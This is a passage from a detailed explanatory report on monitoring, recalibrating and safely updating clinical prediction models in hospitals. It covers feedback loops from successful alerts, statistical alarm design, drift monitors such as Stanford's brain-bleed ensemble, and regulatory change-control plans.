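| Calibration intercept (ideally 0) | −1.17 | 0.36 | −0.07 |
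| Calibration slope (ideally 1) | 1.37 | 1.37 | 0.88 |
| Average gap between predicted and observed risk | 19 points | 4 points | 1 point |

The intercept shift removed most of the error, and logistic recalibration removed most of the rest. But the recalibrated model's sensitivity, the share of malnourished patients it flagged, fell from 75% to 35%. Its specificity, the share of other patients it left unflagged, rose from 74% to 93%. Among the 4,005 malnourished patients in the 2023 group, a drop in sensitivity of that size would mean about 1,600 more missed cases.

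Sensitivity fell because the hospitals had chosen their thresholds using the original, inflated scores. Each had picked a value between 0.44 and 0.58 to balance missed cases against false alarms, and far fewer patients reached those values after recalibration. Liou and colleagues expect that lower thresholds would restore the sensitivity, but they did not test any. A hospital that installs recalibrated scores should choose new thresholds at the same time, or it may lose most of its useful alerts.

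The original errors also differed between groups of patients. The calibration intercept was −1.49 for women and −0.88 for men, so the model overestimated women's risk more. The intercepts for Black and White patients were closer, at −1.07 and −1.17, and the slopes were 1.43 and 1.29. After logistic recalibration, the intercepts were −0.11 for women, 0 for men, 0 for Black patients and −0.15 for White patients. The recalibrated model flagged only 27% of malnourished women. Women's scores had been the most inflated, so the correction probably pushed more of them below the old cutoffs.

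The gap between men and women nearly disappeared, which suggests that the researchers fitted a separate correction for each group. A single shift for everyone would have moved men's and women's scores equally and left the gap in place. To get the same result, a hospital would have to use a patient's sex or race to calculate the score, and justify doing so.

The study included only patients whom a dietitian had examined, and dietitians used the model to choose whom to examine. The model therefore influenced which outcomes were available for its own recalibration. The corrected risks may be inaccurate for patients with low scores whom no dietitian examined.

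### When a successful alert looks like a false one

MUST-Plus affects who gets a diagnosis, but it does not stop patients from arriving malnourished. Many other hospital models predict events that staff try to prevent, and recalibrating those models can undo their benefit.

Suppose an alert flags 100 patients, each of whom has a 40% risk of deteriorating under usual care. Because of the alert, staff treat 80 of them early. The treatment lowers each one's risk by 25 percentage points, so 20 of the 100 patients deteriorate instead of 40. An analyst then compares the predicted risk of 40% with the observed rate of 20% and recalibrates the model to predict 20%. If the alert threshold is 30%, similar patients no longer trigger an alert, staff don't treat them early, and 40 in every 100 deteriorate again.

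Lenert, Matheny and Walsh described this problem in their 2019 paper *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*. They argued that the more effective a model and the treatment it prompts are, the faster the model will appear to degrade, and that refitting may not be the best response.

The effect can look just like ordinary drift. Treatment prevents events mainly among patients with high scores, so high predictions become too high while low ones stay accurate, and the calibration slope falls. Treatment seems unlikely to explain the falling slopes in Kopanitsa's Systems A and B, because the falls were not clearly linked to staff responses to alerts, but Kopanitsa did not measure the effect of treatment directly.

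In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023), Vaid and colleagues estimated how much a model could worsen when retrained on outcomes that its own warnings had changed. Using records of 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston, they simulated staff who followed the warnings to varying degrees, with treatments of varying effectiveness. After one retraining, with sensitivity held at 90%, a model that predicted death lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity, so it raised more false alarms to catch the same share of deaths.

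Using one model could also worsen another's performance. A new model for predicting death lost 8% to 15% of its specificity if the hospital had already been using a model for acute kidney injury, because the earlier model had changed the outcomes in the training data. When both models ran at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. These figures come from simulations, and a real hospital rarely knows in advance how often staff will follow a model's advice or how well the treatment will work. Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every case.

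The opposite problem arises when staff use a poor prediction as a reason to withhold treatment. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. They don't receive ECMO, more of them die, and the retrained model predicts a 0% chance. The predictions look increasingly accurate, even though ECMO might have saved some of these patients.

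Good calibration after launch is therefore not always a good sign. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, proved that a model is useless for deciding on treatment if it is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it. If the model had changed treatment in a way that affected outcomes, the same predictions could not have matched the outcomes both times. Their proof assumes a simple setting in which doctors previously treated everyone or no one and the model adds one yes-or-no fact about the patient.

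### Recalibrating against what would have happened

The useful number for a preventive alert is the patient's risk if staff don't respond to the alert. Nobody can observe that risk for a patient they have treated, so every remedy has to estimate it or avoid needing it.

All the estimation methods need a record of which patients' care the model influenced. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* quotes Vaid recommending that health systems promptly start tracking these patients. But the record alone does not show how the patients would have fared without the model.

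Withholding the alert from a randomly chosen group of patients does show this, because their outcomes reveal the untreated risk. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, object that this becomes hard to defend once the tool is part of standard care, since patients without the alert may come to harm. A hospital can instead randomise whole wards, but a trial can take years, and by then the model may have drifted again. However, Harris, Bonnici and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical deployment environments*, report that a small team at NYU Langone completed ten randomised trials of alerts based on fixed rules in a year. Randomisation is easiest to justify before launch, or when clinicians don't know whether the alert helps.

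Another approach is to add treatment to the model as an input, so that it can learn that treated patients do better. This works only if the model also includes all the factors that led doctors to treat some patients and not others. Doctors usually treat the sickest patients, so a model without those factors may associate treatment with higher risk and raise its predictions for treated patients. Ansari and colleagues warn that this can make the mismatch worse. Balcarcel and colleagues favour models that predict a patient's risk under each possible treatment. Developers would ideally build these from randomised trials, but few hospitals have suitable trial data.

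Ansari and colleagues propose correcting the performance figures instead. They estimate how well the treatment works and how much more often staff have given it since the model's launch, then add the prevented events back in. In the example above, staff treated 80 more patients per 1,000, and treatment lowered each one's risk by 25 percentage points, preventing 20 events. Adding these to the 20 observed events gives 40 per 100 alerts, which matches the model's predictions, so the model needs no recalibration.

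In the simulations, when treatment had become 16 percentage points more common, ignoring this effect produced errors of about 40% in sensitivity and 65% in the share of alerts that were correct. The corrected figures stayed close to the true values. In practice, the correction depends on an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect, which nobody can fully verify. It also assumes one prediction per patient, so it would not suit a score that keeps updating, like the one at Stanford.

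Their equations also suggest a simpler check, which is to look at calibration among patients who never trigger an alert. If staff respond only to alerts, the model cannot change these patients' outcomes. If predictions for them have become wrong too, successful alerts cannot fully explain the errors, and the model has probably drifted. The check is weaker where clinicians can see every score, because they may also act on a high score just below the alert threshold.

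Scotland faced this problem when it replaced version 3 of SPARRA with version 4. GPs could already see the version 3 scores and may have given extra care to people at high risk, so some dangerous conditions could have looked safer in the data used to build version 4. Liley and colleagues suggest showing GPs whichever of the two scores is higher. This protects people whose risk the new version underestimates, but it makes ranking and calibration slightly worse and requires the health service to keep running the old model.

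### Generative tools

A generative tool that produces no risk estimate has no intercept or slope to adjust, but its answers can still drift. Guan and colleagues cite a study in which researchers gave GPT-4, a language model from 2023, the same radiology exam questions several months apart, and it chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Fixing drift in such a tool usually means changing its instructions, its reference documents or the model itself. For example, if a summary tool relies on an outdated guideline, a hospital may be able to fix the problem by updating the documents the tool searches, without retraining the model.

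A tool can be recalibrated if it also produces a number that people can check. Some systems estimate how likely each answer is to be wrong, and Harris and colleagues recommend sending the most uncertain cases to a human expert. Clinicians can review a random sample of answers and record which contain errors. Analysts can then use logistic recalibration or isotonic regression to match the tool's estimates to the actual error rate, and reset the cutoff for human review. They can do the same for a second AI system that grades the first one's output, using clinicians' judgements as the outcomes. Recalibration helps people choose which answers to check, but it doesn't reduce the number of errors in the tool's text.

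## Should recalibration follow a calendar or an alarm?

A hospital can recalibrate a model on fixed dates, wait for an alarm, or update the model continuously as outcomes arrive. Recalibration on fixed dates can come too late. Alarms can go off when nothing important is wrong, and continuous updating can make a sound model worse by fitting it to chance variation.

Fixed schedules are the easiest to run. The developers of QRISK, a British model that predicts heart attacks and strokes, update it every year, according to *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, recommends re-evaluating AI tools at least once a year, and more often if a failure would put patients at greater risk. But a fault that starts the day after an annual review can last a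 year. *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* notes that any schedule slower than the drift has this weakness.

A schedule can also change models that don't need it. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* compared several updating methods on simulated patients. When the event rate stayed constant, the updated models were less well calibrated than the one that was not updated. Updating helped when the event rate changed, while the calibration of the model that was not updated worsened in every period.

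Recalibrating a model that is still accurate can make it worse by chance. Suppose a model correctly predicts an average risk of 10%, and a hospital recalibrates it each month on 200 patients. Between about 6% and 14% of those patients will usually have the event, so recalibration could move the model's average prediction anywhere in that range. With 5,000 patients, the range narrows to about 9% to 11%.

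Continuous updating runs this risk with every batch of patients. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, warn that it can fit noise and lose accuracy unnoticed, especially for small groups of patients. It also needs a steady supply of outcome data, and it leaves engineers without a fixed version to examine when something goes wrong. The model may also adapt to a broken data feed, or to outcomes that its own alerts have improved, before anyone has looked for the cause.

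Frequent updates work better when they are small. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that every updating strategy tested did better than leaving the model unchanged. Recalibration did best at the shortest intervals. Refitting never did better than recalibration and often needed much more data to match it.

An alarm is meant to provide the benefit of updating without needless changes. The COVID-19 survival models in *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* used one. After every 500 patients, the software checked calibration among the latest 2,000 and updated the model only if the error had passed a set limit. The models stayed well calibrated through later waves of the pandemic.

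### Four policies over nine years of loans

The most direct comparison of calendars and alarms comes from lending. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, used 1.35 million loans issued in the United States between 2007 and 2018, about 20% of which ended in default. They trained a model on the loans issued before 2010, then tested four policies on each of the next nine years:

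- Never update the model.
- Recalibrate it every year by isotonic regression, using the previous year's loans.
- Retrain it every year on the previous three years' loans.
- Update it only after an alarm.

The alarm policy first measured how far the inputs had shifted from recent years. If the shift was small, it did nothing. If the shift was moderate and the calibration error had passed a limit, it recalibrated the model. If the shift was large, it retrained the model and recalibrated the new version if calibration or ranking had become poor.

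Rahman and Tabassum set the cost of a recalibration at 1 unit and the cost of a retraining at 5. They also measured volatility, the average year-to-year change in AUROC and calibration error, added together.

| Policy | Cost | Average AUROC | Average calibration error | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 0.608 | 3.5 points | 0.032 |
| Recalibrate yearly | 9 | 0.608 | 2.6 points | 0.042 |
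| Retrain yearly | 45 | 0.661 | 2.5 points | 0.031 |
| Update after an alarm | 12 | 0.641 | 3.2 points | 0.029 |

The alarm policy retrained the model once and recalibrated it twice. It improved AUROC by more than half as much as yearly retraining did, at about a quarter of the cost. At the stated prices, those three repairs account for 7 of the policy's 12 cost units, so the other 5 may be a charge for the initial training. Yearly retraining still gave the best ranking and calibration.

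The case for the alarm policy therefore depends on how much an organisation values low cost and stability. Its advantage in stability is uncertain because, with only nine years of data, the uncertainty ranges for volatility overlap almost completely (0.026 to 0.069 for the alarm policy and 0.028 to 0.066 for yearly retraining). Rahman and Tabassum also chose the alarm's limits by trying 69 settings on the same nine years, so the policy would probably do worse on new data.

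Low volatility is also a doubtful goal for a hospital, because a model that is equally wrong every year has no volatility, and successfully repairing it adds some. One of the other settings cost 11 units and had an average calibration error of only 2.6 points, with the same AUROC. Rahman and Tabassum preferred the setting in the table because it was less volatile, although its calibration error was higher.

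Yearly recalibration reduced the average error but made it vary more from year to year. Rahman and Tabassum attribute this to overreaction to short-term noise. But with about 150,000 loans in an average year, chance alone should have had little effect. More likely, each correction suited the previous year and was already out of date when it was applied.

That problem should also arise in medicine, where hospitals correct a current model using data from past patients. The general approach of matching the size of the repair to the size of the fault should apply there too. The study's costs and limits do not, because a hospital has far fewer cases and a missed diagnosis is not comparable to a bad loan. The study also assumed that each year's defaults were known as soon as the year ended, so it left out the label lag that makes the decision hard in a hospital.

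### Building an alarm

Only 9% of FDA-registered healthcare AI tools had a plan for surveillance after launch, according to a review that Dolin and colleagues cite. They argue that monitoring should use formal statistical tests with known error rates instead of occasional manual checks. To set up this monitoring, a hospital has to choose a reference period, a metric, a tolerated loss, a test and a response.

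A hypothetical hospital uses a model to flag patients with sepsis. The reference period should be a time when the model was working and the hospital had checked its outcomes, such as the first six months of use. The developer's validation results are a poor substitute because the hospital's patients and data feeds may never have matched the developer's. In this example, the model flagged 80% of the patients who turned out to have sepsis in the reference period.

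The metric here is sensitivity, because a missed case is the error the hospital most wants to avoid. A metric based on inputs would be available sooner, but it can trigger an alarm over a harmless change. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) tested a tumour classifier on slide images from two hospitals whose scanners differed from those at the reference sites. By two common measures, the images at both hospitals had shifted about 25 times as much as ordinary variation would explain. The AUROC fell by about 0.25 at one hospital and rose slightly at the other. By a third measure, the shift was twice as large at the hospital where the AUROC rose.

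The model's confidence was a better guide in that study. Its predictions moved closer to 50% at the hospital where it failed and further from 50% at the other. But two hospitals are not much evidence, and a model can be confident and wrong. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, note that neural networks tend to overstate their confidence, particularly for common classes. Their method corrects each class separately before using confidence to estimate accuracy, which reduced the estimation error by 43% on real-world classification tasks. They designed it mainly for changes in how images are acquired. It would not reliably detect a change like the one that undermined EuroSCORE, where similar patients became less likely to die.

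The tolerated loss is the largest decline the hospital will accept without acting. Dolin and colleagues advise basing it on what would matter clinically. If the hospital in the example tolerates a loss of 5 percentage points, it tests whether sensitivity has fallen below 75%. Dolin and colleagues also describe testing against a fixed minimum, which protects against a slow decline. Without that minimum, a hospital that renews its reference period every year could lose almost 5 points a year without triggering an alarm.

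The test has to allow for chance. With 100 sepsis cases a month and a 5% significance level, the alarm should go off only if the model flags 67 or fewer of them. If sensitivity has dropped to 70%, the alarm will go off in only about 30% of months. With 400 cases, the limit rises to 285, and the test detects the same drop about 73% of the time. At a small hospital, a month without an alarm is therefore weak evidence that the model is working.

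Before the first alarm, the hospital should decide who will investigate and how soon, and require them to check the data feeds before choosing a repair. After an alarm, the hospital may also need to consider whether to stop using the model, but a test result alone is not enough to decide this, because stopping has its own risks.

### Why repeated tests need correcting

A 5% significance level means that a single test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If a hospital tests a stable model for any decline every month, the chance of no false alarms in a year is 0.95^12, or 54%. The chance of at least one is therefore 46% in a year, and 95% over five years.

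A hospital that monitors 40 stable models in this way runs 480 tests a year and can expect about 24 false alarms, or one every two weeks. Testing each model separately for women, men and several age groups would multiply the number of false alarms. Staff who investigate that many may stop taking real alarms seriously.

False alarms are much rarer if the hospital tolerates some decline in the model's performance. If the sepsis model still catches 80% of cases, its chance of flagging 67 or fewer out of 100 is well under 1% a month. The chance of a false alarm reaches the full 5% only if the hospital tolerates no decline, or if the model has already declined exactly to the limit.

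The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. Twelve monthly tests at the 0.4% level have a combined false alarm risk of just under 5%. But each test is then more likely to miss a real decline. Monitoring also has no planned end, so the number of tests is unknown. *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026) proposes limiting the chance of any false alarm within a moving window, such as the most recent year. In its simulations, the method stayed within the chosen limit, while standard corrections were either too strict or failed to control false alarms. For a hospital with many models, Dolin and colleagues recommend methods that control the proportion of alarms that are false.

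A sequential test avoids the problem differently, by adding up evidence patient by patient. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes anytime-valid tests, a type of sequential test whose error guarantees hold no matter how often people check the results or when they decide to stop.

A simple version works like a series of bets against the model. Suppose the model gives a group of patients a 10% risk, and the hospital worries that their true risk has fallen to 5%. The hospital starts with a score of 1. For each patient who has the event, it multiplies the score by 0.05/0.10, or 0.5. For each patient who doesn't, it multiplies the score by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. If the 10% prediction is right, the bets are fair and the score doesn't grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, so the hospital can check it every day and raise an alarm at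 20 without exceeding that risk of a false alarm. If the true risk is 5%, the score reaches 20 after about 180 patients on average.

This test is slow to detect a failure if the model has first worked well for a long time. After 1,000 patients with a true risk of 10%, the score has typically shrunk to about a billionth. If the risk then fell to 5%, it would take about 1,400 more patients for the score to reach 20. Monitors therefore have to restart the count at intervals, and each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

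*Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) uses restarts in a monthly monitor for loan-risk models. The monitor tests only the calibration slope and takes the number of defaults each month as given, so a recession that raises every borrower's risk alike does not trigger it. A hospital could use a similar test to help choose a repair. If overall risk has changed but the slope test does not raise an alarm, shifting the intercept may be enough.

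### Combining a few true outcomes with many estimates

Any test of performance needs true outcomes, which are often scarce. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, supplement a small number of true outcomes with a second model's labels for the remaining cases. "Risk" here means the deployed model's average error, which can be its share of wrong answers or another measure that runs from 0 to 1.

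Suppose a second model labels 1,000 scans, and the deployed AI is wrong on 8% of them according to those labels. Radiologists then label another 100 scans. The AI is wrong on 12% of these according to the radiologists' labels, but on only 9% according to the second model's. The second model understates the error rate by 3 points, so the corrected estimate is 8% plus 3 points, or 11%. This is usually more precise than the 12% from the radiologists' scans alone, if the second model's labels are mostly right.

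The monitor repeats this at every step and averages the results since launch. It then calculates a lower bound for that average and an upper bound for the error in the reference period. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerated loss.

Zhang and colleagues proved that the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a limit the user chooses, however long the monitoring lasts. A poor second model can delay the alarm, but it doesn't raise that chance above the limit. The proof doesn't assume any particular kind of drift, but it does require some true labels at every step, drawn at random from the same cases as the rest.

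In the main experiments, each step supplied one true label and 15 unlabelled cases. In a test with increasingly noisy photographs, the classifier's error passed the tolerated limit at step 600. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor that used only the true labels did so at step 800. A monitor with no true labels raised no alarm during the test. In a test with a language model that answered increasingly difficult questions, the error passed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about steps 500 and 530. Stronger second models shortened the delay further.

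The method shortened the delay by about 20% in the first test and 12% in the second. This is useful where each label takes up a radiologist's time, but the alarm still came long after the fault. Most of these experiments also allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a hospital that allowed only 5% would have to wait longer.

The method is harder to use in a hospital partly because it needs randomly chosen labels. Hospitals often learn the outcome only for patients whom staff decided to examine, as with the dietitians at Mount Sinai, so they would have to pay to examine a random sample of patients.

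The other is the average since launch, which can hide a recent failure. Suppose a hospital tolerates a 15% error rate, and its AI is wrong 10% of the time for two years and then 20%. The average will not pass 15% for another two years. Zhang and colleagues chose the average to detect persistent decline. A hospital that used their method would need to restart the average regularly, as with the betting score.

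### Watching a brain-bleed detector without outcomes

A hospital that buys an AI product usually cannot inspect its code, and it may not learn a patient's outcome until long after the patient has gone home. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) describe the Ensemble Monitoring Model, which they designed at Stanford for this situation. They used 18,370 CT scans from a public competition to train five neural networks to detect bleeding in the brain. The five networks analyze each new scan alongside the commercial product, and the number that agree with the product indicates how much a radiologist should trust its answer.

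They tested it with an FDA-cleared product on 2,919 scans, 45% of which showed a bleed.

| | Product right | Product wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five networks agreed with the product | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 |

Disagreement was a useful warning, because the product was wrong on 35% of the scans where at least one network disagreed, compared with 9% of those where all five agreed. The networks disagreed most often when a bleed was subtle or when something else, such as a tumour or a calcium deposit, looked like one.

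Flagging every disagreement would have required radiologists to recheck 45% of the scans, so Fang and colleagues set stricter limits. They flagged a scan if the product reported a bleed and no more than two of the five networks agreed, or if it reported no bleed and all five disagreed. They estimated the effect for hospital settings with different proportions of bleeds, assuming that radiologists would correct every flagged error. The table shows the relative gain in accuracy, with the rate of needless rechecks in brackets.

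| Scans with a bleed | Product reports a bleed | Product reports no bleed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% (0.89%) | 3.4% (1.1%) |
| 15% | 11% (0.45%) | 1.4% (1.3%) |
| 5% | 38% (0.14%) | 0.41% (1.4%) |

When bleeds are rare, many of the product's positive reports are wrong, so rechecking the doubtful ones helps a lot. Most rechecks of negative reports waste time because those reports are nearly always right. The same monitor may therefore need different limits in an emergency department and an outpatient clinic.

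Agreement is misleading when the networks share the product's weaknesses. All five networks agreed with 138 (23%) of the product's 592 errors. Of these, 117 were missed bleeds, mostly very faint ones or ones on confusing scans, where a radiologist might also want help. Fang and colleagues warn that full agreement on a wrong answer could give clinicians false confidence.

This danger is smaller where bleeds are rarer. In the test, 12% of the scans that the product and all five networks called clear showed a bleed. If only 5% of all scans showed a bleed, the same error rates would put that figure below 1%.

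Networks are more likely to fail together if they were trained on the same data, and Fang and colleagues did not know whether the product's developer had also used the competition scans. A new scanner could cause the same errors in the product and the networks, leaving agreement high while accuracy fell. If a scanner change affects only the networks, it can make a sound product look unreliable. Stanford HAI reports that the monitor's performance also differed by sex, age and race.

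Fang and colleagues suggest that a hospital could detect drift by tracking agreement over weeks or months, but they tested the monitor only on individual scans, so its value as an alarm for recalibration is unproven. A change in agreement would give the hospital a reason to collect true labels, which it would need anyway to recalibrate the product.

### Choosing the interval

A calendar is better suited to checking a model than to recalibrating it. Regular checks ensure that someone examines the model even when no alarm has gone off. An alarm followed by an investigation gives a reason to recalibrate. How often to check depends on the risk to patients, the number of patients and how long it takes to learn the true outcomes.

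The longest acceptable interval between checks depends on risk. If the sepsis model's sensitivity falls by 10 percentage points at a hospital with 100 sepsis cases a month, the model misses 10 more patients each month. Up to 30 extra patients could go unflagged between quarterly checks, and up to 120 between yearly ones. Staff would notice some of them anyway, but a hospital that considers 30 too many needs to check more often than quarterly. A tool that only orders a waiting list can go longer between checks. The radiology societies' statement requires continuous monitoring before any AI operates autonomously.

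The number of patients sets the shortest useful interval. A hospital with 25 sepsis cases a month needs 16 months to collect 400, so a monthly test would rarely detect even a 10-point drop. The hospital can schedule tests by number of patients instead of by month, as with the COVID-19 models, or use a sequential test that adds up the evidence as it arrives. Hospitals that use the same product could also pool their results. Pooling would reveal a fault in the product sooner, but it could hide a fault in one hospital's data feed.

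The delay before outcomes are known (label lag) limits what more frequent tests can achieve. Clalit's model predicts hospital stays over the coming year, so with quarterly tests, up to 15 months could pass before a test includes the complete outcomes of patients affected by a new fault. Monthly tests would shorten that only to 13 months. Monitoring inputs helps far more because it doesn't require waiting for outcomes.

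*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* suggests that radiology departments can shorten the lag by using the radiologist's final report as a substitute for the outcome. It also recommends recording the normal range of inputs when a hospital first accepts a tool, so that a change in equipment or patients can trigger an early re-evaluation. The radiologist's report is a weaker check if the radiologist saw the AI's answer first, because the radiologist may have repeated the AI's mistake.

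## Who may change an authorised system, and how is a bad update caught?

An update meant to repair a model can introduce new faults. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024) examined models that detect collapsed lungs. At new hospitals, their AUROC fell by as much as 0.18. Retraining on a new hospital's data raised it there by up to 0.23, but the retrained models then did much worse at the original hospital. A manufacturer that retrains a model for one hospital and sends it to every customer could therefore make it less accurate at other hospitals.

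Clinicians also learn what to expect from a model. Ötles, Denton and Wiens (2023), in *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*, warn that an update that behaves differently can make clinicians and the model work less well together. Their measure, rank-based compatibility, is the share of patient pairs ranked correctly by the old model that the new model also ranks correctly. A new model can have a higher AUROC but score poorly on this measure if it corrects many old errors while making new ones.

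### Retraining models for children with diabetes

In *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) measured these side effects on records of 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes. The records came from four public US datasets and covered about 11,300 weeks of continuous glucose readings. The models predicted which weeks would be high-risk, defined as weeks when glucose stayed above 250 mg/dL for at least three hours on more than three occasions.

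The researchers divided each dataset into six batches by date and compared four policies. The table shows averages from their analysis by sex, except for the age gap, which comes from a separate analysis. Arbitrariness is how much the prediction for a patient depends on which past cases happened to be in the training sample. The gaps are differences in sensitivity between groups.

| Policy | AUROC | Arbitrariness | Gap by sex | Gap by age |
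|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrain | 0.61 | 0.11 | 21 points | 16 points |
| Retrain on the latest batch | 0.61 | 0.11 | 13 points | 17 points |
| Retrain on a random sample of all past data | 0.64 | 0.10 | 17 points | 13 points |
| Retrain on all past data | 0.65 | 0.07 | 16 points | 12 points |

Retraining on the latest batch did not improve the AUROC. Random samples of about the same size gave better results, so the problem was probably that one batch covers too short a period, not just that it contains too few patients. Bilionis and colleagues conclude that retraining on the latest batch consistently widened the gaps between groups. Their averages only partly support this, because the policy produced the largest gap by age but the smallest by sex.

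Up to 7% of predictions switched between high and low risk from one retraining to the next. A family could see a warning disappear although nothing about the child had changed. Among patients from lower-income households, 5.4% had more than a fifth of their predictions switch, compared with 3.6% of those from higher-income households. In a study of this size, that difference is only a few children. The models were also weak, so the figures may not apply to better ones.

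Checks on whether an update has widened such gaps are prone to error. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) found that some methods of comparing the gaps before and after an update give definite answers more often but are also wrong more often.

### When only some patients have the new data

Adding a new source of data to a clinical model can harm patients who don't have that data. In *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026) simulated an update that added laboratory results to an emergency department model. They used 78,475 past visits and made each prediction three hours after arrival, when some patients had no results yet. They also retrained the model on its old inputs to separate the effect of the new data from the effect of retraining.

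Each version flagged the 20% of visits with the highest predicted risk of hospital admission. The version that used laboratory results caught more admitted patients overall. But among admitted patients who had no laboratory results, it caught 4.2%, compared with 18.8% for the version retrained on the old inputs. At a second hospital, the figures were 4.9% and 22.6%.

Sicker patients were more likely to have had tests, and patients with results moved up the list. A seriously ill patient who had not had tests yet could drop off the list. The update also improved calibration, so a hospital that checked only overall accuracy and calibration would have approved it. Setting separate alert thresholds for patients with and without results restored most or all of the lost detections, with almost no downside for other patients.

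### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

Manufacturers of authorised devices cannot freely make changes like these. In the United States, a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets a manufacturer make listed changes without submitting a new application for each one. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan contain three parts:

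1. A description of the planned changes.
2. The methods for developing, testing and introducing them.
3. An assessment of their impact.

The plan for a hypothetical adult sepsis model lists one change, retraining the model each year on recent adult patients with the same inputs. The methods require each new version to catch at least 80% of sepsis cases among 5,000 recent patients whose records the developers did not use for training. It must also raise no more false alarms than the old version and meet both limits for women, for men and for patients without recent laboratory results. The impact assessment describes possible problems, such as worse predictions for a small group, and how the tests would detect them.

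Under the plan, the manufacturer can release a retrained version that catches 83% of cases and meets the other limits, but not one that catches 77%, even though the plan lists retraining. The manufacturer also cannot use the plan to extend the model to children, however well it works for them, because the plan does not describe that change.

The first PCCPs appeared as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), but retraining seems to have been rare before the 2025 guidance. *Regulating AI Adaptation* found that manufacturers reported retraining on new data for fewer than 2% of FDA-approved AI devices, and new functions or marketing claims for nearly a quarter.

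The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach. After a "substantial modification", a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. A change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider specified and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial. Extending the sepsis model to children would probably require a new review under both sets of rules, while planned retraining might not.

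Under the European rule, a hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's legal duties. The Act's original timetable applied these rules to medical devices from August 2027. Europe's separate rules on changes to medical devices also apply.

### Testing and releasing a new version

An update that meets the manufacturer's limits can still fail at a particular hospital, so the hospital should test it too. It can first run the old and new versions on a frozen test set, a fixed collection of past cases with known outcomes that the developers have not used for training. Because both versions receive the same cases, any difference in their results comes from the software. Staff should count how many patients move above or below the alert threshold under the new version and check who they are, including those with missing data.

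A frozen test set gradually becomes outdated, and developers who test against it repeatedly may unintentionally tune their models to it. The hospital therefore needs to test on new patients as well.

*Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes the release process in use for PACS-AI, open-source software that runs imaging models on a hospital's own computers. Six hospitals have installed it. Before deploying a model, a hospital must reproduce the developers' predictions on 10 benchmark exams supplied with it. The team added this check after finding that different versions of PyTorch, the software that runs many neural networks, processed images differently and gave inconsistent results. Ten exams can reveal a faulty installation but are far too few to measure accuracy.

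Each model must then go through silent mode. The platform checks the hospital's image archive, usually every 60 seconds, for new scans that suit the model. It copies them, runs the model and records the input, output, time and model version. If the old version runs on the same scans, staff can tell whether the update is an improvement once they know the outcomes.

Live scans can reveal problems that a carefully selected test set would miss. At the Montreal Heart Institute, three models that read X-ray videos of the heart's arteries failed on 92 of 607 jobs in June and July 2026. Every failure occurred because the imaging study contained no images of the kind the model needed. The platform shows a reason when a model does not run, so staff don't mistake a missing result for a normal one.

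Silent mode cannot show how clinicians will respond to a new version, so a hospital can then release the update on one ward and keep using the old version elsewhere. If the old version also keeps running silently on that ward, staff can compare both versions on the same patients, but they have to allow for any events that the new version's alerts prevent.

Feedback from clinicians can give early warning of a bad update. Over 13 weeks, clinicians in Montreal rated 14.9% of the AI reports, and 78% of their 638 ratings were positive. The most common complaint was a missed finding, cited in 41 of the 140 negative ratings. Kadoury and colleagues caution that the ratings do not measure accuracy, because clinicians review flagged and disputed cases more often than others. A sudden fall in the share of positive ratings after an update would still be a good reason to investigate.

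If a model's performance gap between groups exceeds a set limit, PACS-AI's rules require another validation in silent mode, and then rollback if the problem remains. A hospital can restore the old version reliably only if it has kept the model along with the model's thresholds, software libraries and input-preparation code. Rollback also brings back the fault the update was meant to fix. If neither version is safe, the hospital needs to suspend the system and switch to a fallback.

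### How a series of acceptable updates can make a model worse

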